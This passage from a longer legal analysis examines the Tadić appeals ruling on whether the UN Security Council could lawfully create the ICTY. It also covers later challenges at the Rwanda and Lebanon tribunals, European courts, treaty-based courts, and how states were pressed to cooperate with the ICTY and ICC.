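If Tadić had won, the tribunal would have lost its only defendant and its legal basis, and the judges might well have lost their positions. It is reasonable to doubt whether judges in that position can be impartial. Sidhwa admitted that even an appeal within the tribunal might not look strictly impartial on this question, because the judges rotated. He replied that no independent body stood above the tribunal, and that a defendant's chance of getting the Council itself to examine his objections was "far too remote, if not non-existent". The tribunal therefore had to decide the question, even against its own interests.

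Tadić, at least, had no other court in which to challenge the Council's action. Only states can bring cases before the ICJ, and the two states most closely involved, Bosnia and Germany, had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction without conditions. The General Assembly or the Council could have asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion, but Tadić could not make them do so.

If Germany had tried Tadić instead of transferring him, he could also have complained about his trial to the Human Rights Committee, a UN body that hears individuals' complaints against states that have accepted its procedure. The trial judges agreed that this right did not appear to extend to international tribunals, and they made a similar comment about the European Convention on Human Rights. They thought that only a new protocol could fill the gap, and that the gap did not affect their jurisdiction.

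The judges had an interest in the tribunal's survival whether or not they ruled on its legality. The trial judges kept it running by declining to review its creation, and the appeals judges did so by reviewing and approving it. This conflict of interest is a good reason to send the question to an outside court, but if no such court is available, it is not a reason to refuse to rule. The appeals judges at least had to publish legal reasons that others could criticise, as other judges later did.

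### Rwanda: the same challenge, and a narrower rule

The Rwanda tribunal's judges faced the question in the case of Joseph Kanyabashi, decided on 18 June 1997. They heard his challenge as an objection to jurisdiction, but deferred to the Council more than the appeals judges in Tadić had. According to *Prosecutor v. Kanyabashi, Decision on Jurisdiction* (Morris, 1998), they held that the existence of a threat to the peace depends on social and political factors that a trial court cannot weigh objectively. The threat nevertheless looked real to them, because refugees, many of them armed, had crossed into neighbouring countries and might destabilise them. Kanyabashi's lawyers filed an appeal without stating their grounds, received more time, and then withdrew it on 6 August, so the appeals judges never ruled on it. In 2001 other trial judges at the same tribunal said plainly in *Karemera* that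 they had no authority to review the Council's decisions.

Judges at both tribunals then made the challenge harder to bring early in a case. In February 2000 the Rwanda tribunal adopted a rule that defined a motion on jurisdiction as a claim that the charges fell outside the people, places, dates or crimes covered by its statute. The appeals judges in Tadić had rejected a definition close to this one. The ICTY adopted a similar rule.

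In 2004, the new rule blocked an appeal that Joseph Nzirorera had brought with an argument unavailable to Tadić. He accepted that the Council could create the Rwanda tribunal in 1994, when there was a threat to the peace, but said that there was no such threat by 2004, so the tribunal could no longer bring new charges. In the ICTR's *Decision Pursuant to Rule 72(E) of the Rules of Procedure and Evidence* (2004), three appeals judges dismissed his appeal without deciding whether he was right. He could still ask the trial judges to certify the question for appeal, or raise it after a conviction. The tribunals' own judges had written the rules that took away defendants' automatic early appeal, which had spared them a possibly pointless trial.

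The ICTY's appeals judges also became more careful. Momčilo Krajišnik, a Bosnian Serb leader, contested the tribunal's establishment again in the proceedings that led to the ICTY's *Decision on Motion challenging Jurisdiction* (2000), and his trial went ahead. In 2006 he objected to a Council resolution that had extended one judge's mandate. The appeals judges ruled that the resolution did not interfere with the tribunal's judicial work but expressly avoided claiming authority to decide whether it was valid.

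### Lebanon: a refusal to follow Tadić

In 2007 the Council used Chapter VII to create the Special Tribunal for Lebanon to try those responsible for the bombing that killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri. Lawyers for Salim Ayyash and his co-defendants argued that the bombing had not threatened international peace and that the Council had abused its powers. In the tribunal's *Decision on the Defence Appeals Against the Trial Chamber's Decision* (2012), four of the five appeals judges held that they could not review the Council's resolution and said that the reasoning in Tadić did not persuade them.

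They objected first to the word "incidental", because a finding that the resolution creating a court was invalid would end all the court's cases and undo the Council's decision. They also pointed out that the ICJ had given its views in *Namibia* and *Effect of Awards* as advisory opinions, which UN organs had requested and which did not bind them, whereas nobody had asked the ICTY for advice. Finally, they saw no standard for reviewing the Council. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council need not explain how it weighed the facts, so judges could only speculate about whether it had been right.

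The first objection shows that "incidental" is a misleading word for a ruling with such large effects, but it does not quite defeat the argument in Tadić, because a court that finds it has no lawful power is declining to try someone, not giving the Council an order. The objection about standards applies mainly to the Article 39 finding. On the Council's choice of measure, the majority observed that the list in Article 41 is not exhaustive and that the Council had created tribunals twice before. This was a legal answer to a question they had just said they could not decide. Two paragraphs later they criticised their own trial judges for discussing the merits after refusing to review the resolution.

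Judge David Baragwanath, the presiding judge, dissented on whether the court could review the lawfulness of the Council's action. He relied on *Boddington*, a British case about a ban on smoking in railway carriages, in which the House of Lords held that the first criminal court should have considered the defence that the ban was unlawful. Baragwanath thought an international criminal court had the same duty to consider every arguable defence, including that the court itself had no lawful basis. No other court was dealing with the issue, so he thought the accused would otherwise lose on it without a ruling. He would have allowed only limited scrutiny, and he agreed with his colleagues that the challenge failed.

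### The European courts

ICTY detainees also complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention. Mladen Naletilić, a Bosnian Croat commander, challenged Croatia's decision to hand him over. The court rejected his complaint in 2000, expressing confidence in the guarantees of impartiality and independence in the tribunal's statute and rules. Slobodan Milošević's complaint against the Netherlands failed in 2002 because he had not used all his remedies in the Dutch courts. In 2009 the court rejected complaints from Stanislav Galić and Vidoje Blagojević, whom the tribunal had convicted, because the Netherlands was not responsible for the tribunal's actions merely because it sat in The Hague. The court did not review resolution 827 in any of these cases.

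People have had more success challenging the measures that governments take to carry out a resolution. In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice declined to review the Security Council's sanctions against suspected terrorists, but it reviewed the EU regulation that applied them and annulled it as far as it concerned the applicants. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to Swiss measures in *Nada* (2012). The majority at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon cited both cases as evidence that courts do not review the Council itself.

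### Where a new body could expect a challenge

Anyone who founds a court by resolution should expect its first defendant to contest its legality. The founders may have to wait for an answer, since the appeals ruling in Tadić came 28 months after resolution 827. Once Tadić's lawyers had filed their motion, however, the two rounds of argument took only 101 days. That is a short delay compared with the time that could be wasted if the problem were discovered after a full trial. The founders can also state in the statute who may hear such a challenge and at what stage. Forbidding the court to hear one would be riskier, since the appeals judges in Tadić noted that such limits are controversial when they threaten a court's independence.

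The appeals judges' argument depended on the ICTY being a court, so it does not extend to an inspectorate or licensing agency, which has no inherent power to rule on its own legality. A company that objected to an inspection would probably have to go to a national or regional court and challenge the law or order by which its government carried out the resolution. It might win in one country and lose in another. The resolution would still bind both governments under international law, so the government that lost in court could not obey both the court and the Council.

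States have slightly better access to the ICJ, where one government can question a resolution during a dispute with another if the court has jurisdiction over both. Sidhwa thought this was not enough. He warned that members with no remedy against a doubtful Council decision might defy it together or leave the UN, and he urged the UN to create a remedy. Without one, the Council or the General Assembly could still ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion before a new body opens. The judges would not be ruling on the legality of their own court, but the process would take time, and an unfavourable opinion, though not binding, would give every reluctant government a reason to refuse to cooperate.

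## Whether the UN Charter lets the Council create a court

Once the appeals judges in Tadić had decided that they could examine the tribunal's legality, they upheld it in 23 paragraphs and upheld the tribunal's priority over national courts in another 16. Tadić's lawyers had argued, for ten reasons, that only a treaty or a Charter amendment could create such a court. In paragraph 26 of the ICTY appeals ruling, the judges said they would answer only some of these reasons themselves. For the rest, they let stand the answers in the ICTY (1995) trial decision of 10 August.

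The appeals judges' reasoning can be restated as six questions, which can also be asked about other bodies the Council creates.

| Question | Paragraphs | Answer in 1995 | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a threat to the peace? | 28–30 | Yes; the Council has wide discretion, but the law limits it | Where those limits lie |
| 2. Does Article 41 cover a court? | 31–36 | Yes; its list gives examples only | Whether Chapter VII contains any wider power |
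| 3. Can an organ without judicial power create a court? | 37–38 | Yes, as a means of restoring peace | How far the Council may interfere in the court's cases |
| 4. Must the court succeed in bringing peace? | 39 | No | Whether a measure with no prospect of success would be lawful |
| 5. Is the court "established by law"? | 41–47 | Yes; a competent organ set it up properly, with fair-trial guarantees | What happens if its procedure later becomes unfair |
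| 6. Does its priority over national courts violate sovereignty? | 49–64 | No | How much this depended on the consent of Bosnia and Germany |

### 1. Is there a threat to the peace?

In paragraph 28 the judges rejected the idea that the Council stands above the law. A treaty created the UN, so the Council cannot go beyond the powers of the organisation as a whole, take over powers the Charter gives to another organ, or act against the UN's purposes and principles. Within those limits its discretion under Article 39 is very wide. The judges thought a court could assess an "act of aggression" more easily than a "threat to the peace", which they called more of a political concept.

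The judges did not have to say exactly where the limits lie, because Tadić's lawyers had by then conceded that the war threatened the peace. They also thought the war qualified whether it was international or internal. Fighting between states is literally a breach of the peace, and the Council had treated civil wars in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia as threats to the peace, with the General Assembly's encouragement. The judges took this practice as evidence of how UN members in general understood Article 39.

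José Alvarez, an American professor of international law, was one critic of the ruling. His paper *The Likely Legacies of Tadic* listed six conclusions that he expected governments or human-rights lawyers to contest, one of which was the inclusion of civil wars. He pointed out that Article 2(4) of the Charter bans force only between states, and he doubted that governments facing unrest at home would welcome the judges' reading. He was probably right about the governments, but Article 2(4) does not help his legal argument much, because it restrains states, while Article 39 gives the Council a power, in different words.

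More worryingly, a test based on practice has no obvious limit. According to *The UN Security Council as legislator* (Ogunlade, 2014), the Council has also treated economic, social and ecological instability as threats to the peace. If the Council's own practice were enough to define a threat to the peace, the Council could widen its powers by exceeding them. The appeals judges partly avoided this problem by relying on how the UN's members as a whole understood the term, so their reasoning would give less support to a finding that most states rejected.

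The defence had also complained that the Council had created no tribunal for other wars with similar crimes. The trial judges replied that the Council's failure to act elsewhere did not make its action in Yugoslavia unlawful. Article 39 does not require the Council to treat similar cases the same way, although selective justice may damage a court's reputation.

### 2. Does Article 41 cover a court?

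The Council cited Chapter VII in resolution 827 without naming an article, so the judges had to decide which one applied. They ruled out Article 42 because it covers armed force, and Article 40 because it covers provisional measures, and a court does more than keep a situation from getting worse. They concluded that the Council's power to create the court came from Article 41.

Tadić's lawyers argued that Article 41 lists economic and diplomatic measures and does not suggest a court. The judges replied that these are only examples. They read the article as requiring only that a measure not involve armed force, and a court meets that condition. The defence had already conceded to the trial judges that the list was incomplete.

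Another argument was that Article 41 covers only measures carried out by states, not those the UN carries out through its own organs. The judges relied on the article's grammar to answer this. Its first sentence lets the Council decide what measures "are to be employed", without specifying who will employ them, and then adds that the Council may call on members to apply them. The judges read the list of examples as belonging to this second part. They added in paragraph 36 that if the UN can act through its members, it can also act directly when it has the resources, and that it relies on members only because it usually lacks them.

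Alvarez thought this last point would let the UN override states' sovereign rights and would have surprised the Charter's drafters. He had good reason to object, since the UN may depend on states' police and armies partly because states want some control over it, and not only because it lacks resources. But the judges did not need the point, because their reading of the first sentence already covered a court run by the UN.

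Twenty years later, the legal scholar Johan van der Vyver attacked the ruling more directly, arguing in *The Development of International Law Through the Unauthorised Conduct of International Institutions* (2015) that the Council had probably exceeded its powers. He relied on *eiusdem generis*, a traditional rule of interpretation under which a list of examples limits general words to things of the same kind. He argued that every measure listed in Article 41 cuts off a state's contacts, which a criminal trial does not do. He also argued that powers to punish should be read narrowly, and that the Charter lets the Council act against states but not individuals.

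The first of these arguments is the hardest to dismiss. The words "may include" show that the list in Article 41 is incomplete, but not that the Council can add anything to it. The judges' best answer comes from the structure of Chapter VII. Article 41 covers measures without armed force and Article 42 covers measures with it, so a narrow reading of Article 41 would leave a gap between them. Under that reading, the Council could bomb a country to restore peace but could not create a court to try the people whose crimes had endangered it. The drafters may have intended that, but nothing in the text requires it.

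The trial judges had answered the argument about individuals by reasoning that individuals had committed the crimes that threatened the peace, so the Council had to act on individuals to remove the threat. As a precedent they cited the Lockerbie affair, in which they thought the Council had in substance acted against the two suspects by forcing Libya to surrender them. Van der Vyver replied, correctly, that the Council had addressed its demands to Libya and imposed its sanctions on Libya. The Council's 1993 sanctions on UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, are a better example of action against a target other than a state, though van der Vyver considered these, too, very different from a criminal court.

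Like Boutros-Ghali, the trial judges also argued that the Council was not making new criminal law, because the statute covered only existing crimes. This argument holds only if the tribunal keeps to those crimes. In the same ruling of October 1995, the appeals judges held that the tribunal could try crimes committed in an internal conflict. They also dropped the Nuremberg tribunal's requirement that crimes against humanity be linked to a war of aggression. Alvarez thought these steps raised some doubt about whether the tribunal was applying new law to earlier acts.

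The judges were less clear about whether the Council has any powers under Chapter VII beyond Articles 41 and 42. In paragraph 31 they raised the question and said the two articles were so broad that there was no need to look further, but in paragraph 32 they wrote as if the Council were confined to them. So a lawyer defending a new body would be unwise to cite Tadić for a general power to do whatever peace requires.

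### 3. Can an organ without judicial power create a court?

The defence argued that the Council, as an executive body, could not give a court judicial powers it did not have itself. The judges agreed that the Council has no judicial powers but thought this irrelevant, because the Council had created the court as a tool for its own task of restoring peace, rather than handing over part of its work.

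The Appeals Chamber in *Tadić* gave two examples of the General Assembly creating bodies with powers it did not have itself. The Assembly has no military powers, but it created a peacekeeping force for the Middle East in 1956. It also created the UN staff tribunal, although it is not a court. In *Effect of Awards* the ICJ reasoned that the Assembly created the tribunal by using its Charter power to regulate relations with staff, not by delegating its own functions.

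The staff tribunal shows that a body does not have to be a court to create one, but not that the Council may create a criminal court. The Assembly had a Charter power over staff, and the Council needs a power of its own, so this part of the ruling depends on the judges' reading of Article 41. The trial judges went further and argued that if the Assembly could create a judicial body, the Council surely could too. That does not follow, because the staff tribunal settled employment disputes within the UN, while the ICTY could imprison people who had never worked for it.

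Some commentators have doubted that the ICTY was a subsidiary organ of the Council. According to Van der Vyver, their reasons were that the General Assembly elected the judges from a list that the Council supplied, the Secretary-General nominated the prosecutor, and the prosecutor worked independently. Van der Vyver did not think the label mattered much, because calling the court a subsidiary organ does not settle whether the Charter allows the Council to create that kind of organ.

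Tadić's lawyers also argued that a court created by a political body could not be independent. The trial judges replied that national legislatures are political too and create criminal courts everywhere. They said that a court's independence depends on its constitution, its judges and how they work. They accepted that the Council could abolish the tribunal during its cases for purely political reasons, but said that national legislatures can also abolish courts.

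This comparison is fair up to a point. The trial judges themselves noted that a national constitution may make it harder for some legislatures to do this. Alvarez asked whether the Council could also order the tribunal not to try prominent Serbs if it feared that the trials would endanger peace talks. The appeals judges did not address this, but they had upheld the tribunal as a means of restoring peace, and the Council might cite the same reasoning to stop trials it came to see as an obstacle to peace.

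### 4. Must the court succeed in bringing peace?

Tadić's lawyers filed their challenge while the war was still going on, and they argued that the tribunal had not promoted peace and could not do so. The threat of prosecution did not deter the Bosnian Serb forces who killed thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995.

The trial judges thought it too early to measure the tribunal's effects, as Tadić was the first defendant to appear before it. They noted that Council members had expected it to help deter further crimes and make a lasting peace easier. The appeals judges answered more generally in paragraph 39 that Article 39 lets the Council choose its measures and judge their value, and that it would be a complete mistake to test a measure's legality by whether it later succeeded.

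This must be right, because if legality depended on results, nobody would know when a resolution was adopted whether they had to obey it, and a court created by the Council could become lawful or unlawful as the fighting eased or grew worse. However, the judges did not say whether a measure must have some prospect of helping when the Council adopts it. They wrote that the Council's discretion over suitability has limits, but the only limit they identified in that passage was that the measure must fall within Articles 41 and 42. A court reviewing a measure would probably intervene only if the measure's connection with peace were absurd.

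### 5. Is the court "established by law"?

Besides disputing the Council's powers under the Charter, Tadić relied on his own right to a hearing by an independent tribunal "established by law". Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human-rights treaty, gives this right to anyone facing a criminal charge. The European and American human-rights conventions contain similar wording, and the American one requires a court "previously established by law".

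The appeals judges first held that Tadić had not shown that the rule requiring a court to be "established by law" applied to international courts. In their view, the rule obliges states to organise their own criminal justice properly. But they did not want to suggest that a group of governments could set up an international court as it pleased, so they considered three possible meanings of the phrase and tested the tribunal against each.

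Tadić argued that "established by law" meant created by a legislature, and that the tribunal was the product of a "mere executive order". European human-rights cases against Austria, Belgium and Italy supported his reading, because they treated the phrase as a guarantee that courts would depend on laws made by parliament and not on executive discretion. The appeals judges accepted this reading for national courts but thought it could not apply to the UN, which has no parliament and does not clearly separate legislative, executive and judicial powers.

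Tadić's lawyers argued instead that, because the UN had no legislature, it could not create a criminal court without amending the Charter. The judges answered that the Council does not need to be a legislature if the Charter already gives it the power to act, so the question is again whether Article 41 gives it that power.

In 2006 the appeals judges wrote that the Council had adopted the tribunal's statute "as a legislator", according to IRMCT's *Functions and powers*, a collection of rulings kept by the body that took over the tribunal's remaining work. This description is hard to reconcile with their predecessors' statement that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense. It would have met Tadić's demand for a legislature, but only by conceding that the Council can make law, a power many governments deny it has.

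The appeal judges thought the tribunal had been created by a body that can take binding decisions, since the Council can do so under Chapter VII. They added that the General Assembly had helped to choose the tribunal's judges, approved its budget and praised it in several resolutions. This partly answered the defence's complaint that the Assembly had played no part in creating the tribunal. The trial judges had been less patient with it, saying that the Assembly's involvement would matter only if the tribunal required a Charter amendment.

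The judges preferred to read the requirement as meaning that a court must be created in accordance with the rule of law, which they called the most sensible and most likely meaning for an international court. Under this reading, a competent organ must set up the court and follow the relevant legal procedures, and the court must give defendants a fair trial. The court need not have existed before the crimes. When states drafted the Covenant, Lebanon and Chile proposed the word "pre-established", which would have ruled out ad hoc courts, but the proposals failed. The delegate of the Philippines had objected that no country could then reorganise its courts, and that the same argument could be made against the Nuremberg tribunal.

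The judges found that the ICTY passed this test. Article 21 of its statute copied the Covenant's fair-trial guarantees almost word for word, and other provisions required impartial and competent judges.

Alvarez complained that this turned the right to a court established by law into a right to any court that respects a defendant's other procedural rights. He noted that human-rights advocates had argued for more than that before other tribunals. The text of the Covenant supports him, because it requires fairness, independence and impartiality separately, and "established by law" would be redundant if it only repeated them.

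The judges also required that a competent organ set up the court by a proper procedure, but they had already answered that question when they examined Chapter VII. The trial judges had said openly that Tadić's argument was only another way of saying that the Council had exceeded its powers. A defendant who loses on Article 41 will therefore gain little from the words "established by law" unless he can show that the court is unfair.

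A court could later have trouble meeting that part of the test. According to Alvarez, the trial judges in Tadić also ruled in August 1995 that the prosecutor could call witnesses without identifying them to the accused or his lawyers. One judge partly dissented, and the prosecutor did not use the ruling at Tadić's trial. Many lawyers would consider a trial unfair if the defence could not find out who was testifying. The appeals judges had examined the statute and rules as they stood, and did not say whether a lawfully established court could lose that status by adopting an unfair procedure.

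### 6. Does its priority over national courts violate sovereignty?

Under Article 9 of the statute, the tribunal could ask a national court to give up a case at any stage. Tadić objected that the German authorities were already handling his case properly. The appeals judges replied that Germany had only investigated him and had not tried him. The quality of national proceedings mattered only if the tribunal wanted to try someone a second time. The tribunal could take over an investigation if the case raised issues that could affect its other work.

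The trial judges had held that only the state concerned, not Tadić, could complain about a violation of sovereignty. They cited the Israeli court that had taken the same view when it tried Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. The appeals judges disagreed, holding that a person whose liberty is at stake must be able to use any defence that international law offers, including this one. The ruling did not help Tadić, but it allowed future defendants to raise the same defence.

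Tadić's argument failed mainly because Article 2(7) of the Charter, which protects states' domestic affairs, exempts Chapter VII enforcement measures, and the judges had just held that the tribunal was such a measure. They also relied on the consent of Germany and of Bosnia, which had issued a decree on transferring cases to the tribunal. They added that crimes like those he was charged with concern all of humanity, and that if the tribunal lacked priority over national courts, a state could shield suspects by charging them with ordinary crimes or staging sham trials.

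Alvarez called this last argument circular, since it upheld the tribunal's powers because its purpose would otherwise fail. He was right that a power can be useful without being lawful. The argument about humanity is also insufficient, since it may explain why any country can try a war criminal, but not why an international court should take priority over national courts. The exception in Article 2(7) does answer the objection, provided that the tribunal was a lawful Chapter VII measure. On that reasoning, the tribunal did not need the consent of Bosnia and Germany. Both had consented, however, so the judges never had to rule against a government that was defending its own courts.

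Tadić also claimed a right to be tried by his own national courts, and cited seven national constitutions. The judges found that these mostly protected people against removal from the court the law assigns them, to prevent governments from setting up special courts for political offences without a fair trial. They saw no such danger in the ICTY, and found no exclusive right to a national court in the Covenant or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

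### Whether later acceptance cured any defect

Lawyers still disagree about how well the judges argued. Sidhwa, who sat on the appeal, called the majority's judgment well founded. Swart (2011), in *Tadic Revisited*, considered its reasoning too weak to settle whether the ICTY had been established legitimately. The Council had avoided a treaty to save time, a justification that Alvarez (1997), in *A New Nuremberg?*, called "necessity", but urgency cannot give the Council a power it lacks under the Charter.

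Van der Vyver offered a different defence of the tribunal: the Council had probably exceeded the Charter's limits, but states had then changed the law by accepting what it did. On his theory, an unauthorised act by an international institution can create a new rule of customary law if no text expressly forbids the act and states generally approve of it. He applied the same reasoning to NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, a much more disputed case that shows how much the theory could be used to excuse.

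There is good evidence that the Council's power to create tribunals is generally accepted. The General Assembly supported the ICTY, and the Council used the same method for Rwanda and Lebanon. Ogunlade wrote in 2014 that most lawyers by then accepted the power. But fewer Council members voted for each later tribunal. The 1993 vote for the ICTY was unanimous. In 1994 thirteen members voted for the Rwanda tribunal, while Rwanda voted against it and China abstained, still objecting to the use of Chapter VII. In 2007 only ten voted for the Lebanon tribunal, and China, Russia, Indonesia, Qatar and South Africa abstained. States can abstain for reasons other than legality, so these votes do not disprove general acceptance, though they give no evidence that it was growing.

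Van der Vyver's theory also has a timing problem. If the Council had no power to create a court in 1993 and gained it only as states came to accept the tribunal, the first defendants may have stood trial before the new rule existed. The appeals judges' use of practice avoids this problem, because they treated the Council's earlier responses to civil wars as evidence of what the Charter already meant. If the Charter already allowed the Council to create a court, the ICTY was lawful from its first day and did not depend on states' later acceptance.

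The two views lead to much the same result for a new court of the same kind, because precedents now exist. They differ more for a body with no close precedent. Under one view, its founders could rely on the wording of Article 41 from the start, while under the other, its legality would be uncertain until they saw whether states accepted it.

### Why treaty-based courts face fewer challenges of this kind

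A court founded by treaty does not have to pass most of these tests. States can agree to create one without an Article 39 finding or a broad reading of the list of sanctions. Defendants also have less room to argue that the court was not "established by law". The ICC's statute existed before the crimes that the court tries, which would satisfy even the stricter wording of the American Convention. In many countries a parliament approved ratification, so the court also comes closer to the democratic basis that Tadić demanded.

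A court created by agreement can still face legal challenges. The Special Court for Sierra Leone was based on an agreement between the UN and Sierra Leone, and defendants argued that the government had violated its own constitution by accepting the court. The judges rejected this argument. One filing from that period lists the Tadić ruling and resolution 827 among its legal authorities, even though the Council had not created the Special Court.

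Few people deny that the ICC's members were entitled to found it. The legal dispute, which the United States and China began in 1998, is about whether the court can try citizens of states that never joined. A defendant from such a state can argue that his government never consented to the court, much as Tadić argued that no treaty had created the tribunal trying him. When the Council refers the situation in a non-member state to the ICC, it acts under Chapter VII, so the questions about a threat to the peace and the Council's powers can arise again.

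## Which states and people each court could reach

Although the Tadić ruling held that the ICTY was lawful, the court still needed states to arrest the people it charged and hand them over. Tadić stood trial because Germany arrested him and handed him over. Most of the other people the ICTY charged in its early years were in Serbia, Croatia or Serb-held Bosnia, where the authorities had the same legal duty but ignored it.

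The founders of an international body may want to bind states legally, get their actual cooperation, or have power over the officials and companies of the strongest states. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. The ICTY could give orders to every UN member, but it waited 18 years for its last suspect and never charged a great power's officials with war crimes. The ICC can give orders only to its members, yet it has issued a warrant for the president of a permanent member of the Security Council.

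### The duty to help the ICTY

The ICTY could try people of any nationality for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and the United Nations' *ICTY Statute* (1993) gave it primacy over national courts. Article 29 required every state to cooperate with the tribunal and comply without undue delay with its requests and orders, including orders to find suspects, arrest them and send them to The Hague.

Croatia tested this duty in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. In January 1997 Judge Gabrielle Kirk McDonald issued a subpoena, an order backed by the threat of a penalty, requiring Croatia and its defence minister, Gojko Šušak, to produce documents. Croatia said it was ready to cooperate on the same terms as other states, but denied that the tribunal could subpoena a sovereign state.

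In the ICTY's *Judgement on the Request of the Republic of Croatia for Review* (1997), the appeals judges agreed with Croatia that the tribunal could not subpoena a state, because a subpoena threatens a penalty and the tribunal had no power to punish states. They reasoned that a court does not have this power automatically, and that the statute's drafters would have mentioned it if they had meant to grant it. But they held that the tribunal could issue binding orders to states, rejecting Croatia's argument that the statute gave it jurisdiction only over individuals. The judges replied that the tribunal could try only individuals, but that without police it had to rely on states to arrest them and collect evidence.

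Ordinarily, neither another state nor an international body can order a state to do anything. The judges called the tribunal's power to do so "novel and indeed unique" and traced it to Chapter VII and to UN members' promise to carry out the Council's decisions. All UN members, including those with no part in the war, therefore had to obey the tribunal's orders. Each member owed this duty to all the others, so any of them could demand that a disobedient state comply. A state outside the UN was bound only if it accepted the duty in writing. Switzerland, which did not join the UN until 2002, did so in 1995 by passing a law to implement the statute.

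The judges also required an order to identify specific documents, explain their relevance, avoid unduly burdening the state and allow enough time to comply. A state could not refuse simply by citing national security, though the trial judges could arrange to examine sensitive papers in private. These rules suited a prosecutor who knew roughly what to ask for, but an inspectorate often has to look for things it cannot yet identify. Its founders would therefore need to write broader powers into its statute.

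If a state disobeyed, the tribunal could formally find that it had broken its duty and report this to the Security Council, without recommending what the Council should do. Only the Council could then impose sanctions under Chapter VII. By October 1997 the tribunal's president had reported five failures to cooperate, and the Council had normally responded with a statement by its own president. The appeals judges took this as a sign that the Council accepted the procedure. The Council's usual response also shows that a state risked little by refusing, since a statement did it no material harm.

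Croatia kept resisting. In January 1998 the trial judges ordered it to hand over specified documents within four weeks, and two weeks later it challenged that order too, according to an ICTY press release. It opened the relevant archives only after its president, Franjo Tuđman, died in December 1999. By the time lawyers had examined them, the tribunal had sentenced Blaškić to 45 years. In 2004 the appeals judges cut his sentence to nine years after considering new evidence, including material from those archives that helped his case.

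### How the ICTY got its suspects

By the ICTY's own account, the authorities in Serbia and Montenegro, Croatia and the Serb part of Bosnia at first refused to look for suspects and often protected them. The international troops stationed in Bosnia also passed up chances to arrest them. In mid-1997, four years after resolution 827, the tribunal had eight suspects in custody and more than 50 at large.

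The prosecutor began using sealed indictments in late 1996, so that suspects would not know they were wanted. In the summer of 1997 the NATO-led force in Bosnia, SFOR, became more willing to make arrests. In one early operation, British soldiers in Prijedor, the district Tadić came from, seized one suspect and killed another who resisted. By the end of its mission SFOR had arrested 28 suspects and shot three who resisted, according to IWPR's *SFOR Indictee Arrest Record Mixed* (2005), a report by journalists who covered the tribunal. The arrests also persuaded other suspects to surrender. But SFOR could not follow anyone into Serbia. Thirteen suspects, including the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić and his army commander, Ratko Mladić, were still free when it handed over to a European Union force.

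Foreign governments got further with Serbia by offering it things it wanted. After Milošević lost power in October 2000, his successor, Vojislav Koštunica, repeatedly refused to cooperate with the tribunal. In early 2001 the US State Department made $100 million in aid conditional on cooperation, according to the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. Serbia's government sent Milošević to The Hague on 28 June, the day before an international conference on aid to Yugoslavia.

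The European Union could offer membership. *Balkan Cooperation on War Crimes Issues* (2008), a Congressional Research Service report, recounts that the EU postponed membership talks with Croatia in March 2005 because Croatia had not handed over General Ante Gotovina. The talks opened that October, after the prosecutor reported full cooperation, and police caught Gotovina a few weeks later. In May 2006 the EU suspended talks with Serbia on an association agreement, a step towards membership, and resumed them in June 2007 after Serbia had helped to transfer two more suspects. Serbian authorities arrested Karadžić in July 2008, soon after a government that wanted to join the EU took office.

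The evidence that this pressure worked is mostly timing, and changes of government explain some of the cooperation. Koštunica's government preferred to negotiate surrenders, while the government elected in 2008 was prepared to make arrests. But voters and politicians had reason to prefer cooperation partly because the EU had made it a condition of membership, so the effects of outside pressure and changes of government are hard to separate. Western governments also relaxed their conditions at times. In late 2006 NATO invited Serbia and Bosnia into its partnership programme even though Karadžić and Mladić were still free.

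Serbia arrested Mladić in May 2011 and Goran Hadžić, a former leader of Serbs in Croatia, that July. The ICTY's *20 Years of International Justice* records that the tribunal had then accounted for all 161 people it had indicted. Not all of them stood trial. A tally by Northeastern University, made before the last appeals had finished, lists 89 convictions, 18 acquittals and 13 cases sent to national courts. Another 37 people had died or had their charges withdrawn. The 161 do not include people charged with contempt of court. Serbia later refused to surrender two politicians whom the tribunal had accused of interfering with witnesses, and it kept refusing after reports to the Security Council.

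The legal duty in resolution 827 gave other governments a clear standard to enforce, though it did not produce the arrests by itself. The EU could ask Serbia to meet its existing obligation, and the prosecutor could report on whether Serbia had. The EU could have enforced a treaty obligation in the same way, but only if Serbia had accepted one.

### Where the ICC has jurisdiction

The Rome Statute could not bind every state, so its founders based the ICC's jurisdiction on powers that member states already had. Under Article 12, the court can try a crime if it took place on the territory of a state party or if the accused is a national of one. A state outside the treaty can accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration. These conditions do not apply when the Security Council refers a situation to the court.

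| | ICTY | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The former Yugoslavia | States parties' territory, and anywhere for their nationals |
| Period | From 1991 | From July 2002, or normally from when a state joined, if later |
| States with a duty to cooperate | All UN members | States parties |
| Relation to national courts | Could take over their cases | Steps in only if they are unwilling or unable to act genuinely |
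| If a state refuses | Reported to the Security Council | Judges can refer the refusal to the other members, or to the Council if it referred the situation |

The ICC covers far more territory than the ICTY did, but far fewer states have to cooperate with it. It must also leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it.

The International Criminal Court has 125 member states (van den Berg, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026). The total still includes Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali, which gave notice in June 2026 that they would leave a year later (Human Rights Watch, *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims*, 2026). Britain and France are members, but the other three permanent members of the Security Council are not. The United States and Russia signed the Rome Statute but never ratified it, and later announced that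 they did not intend to join. China never signed. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Israel are not members either. More than half of the world's people live in non-member states.

### Can the ICC try people whose states never joined?

Under Article 12, the ICC can try people of any nationality for crimes committed on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction, so it can charge a Russian for a crime in Ukraine or an American for a crime in Afghanistan. The United States has objected to this since the Rome conference. It argues that a treaty it never joined cannot bind it, and that trying a soldier for carrying out American policy amounts to judging the United States. Van den Berg reports that it still wants the court to try only nationals of member states.

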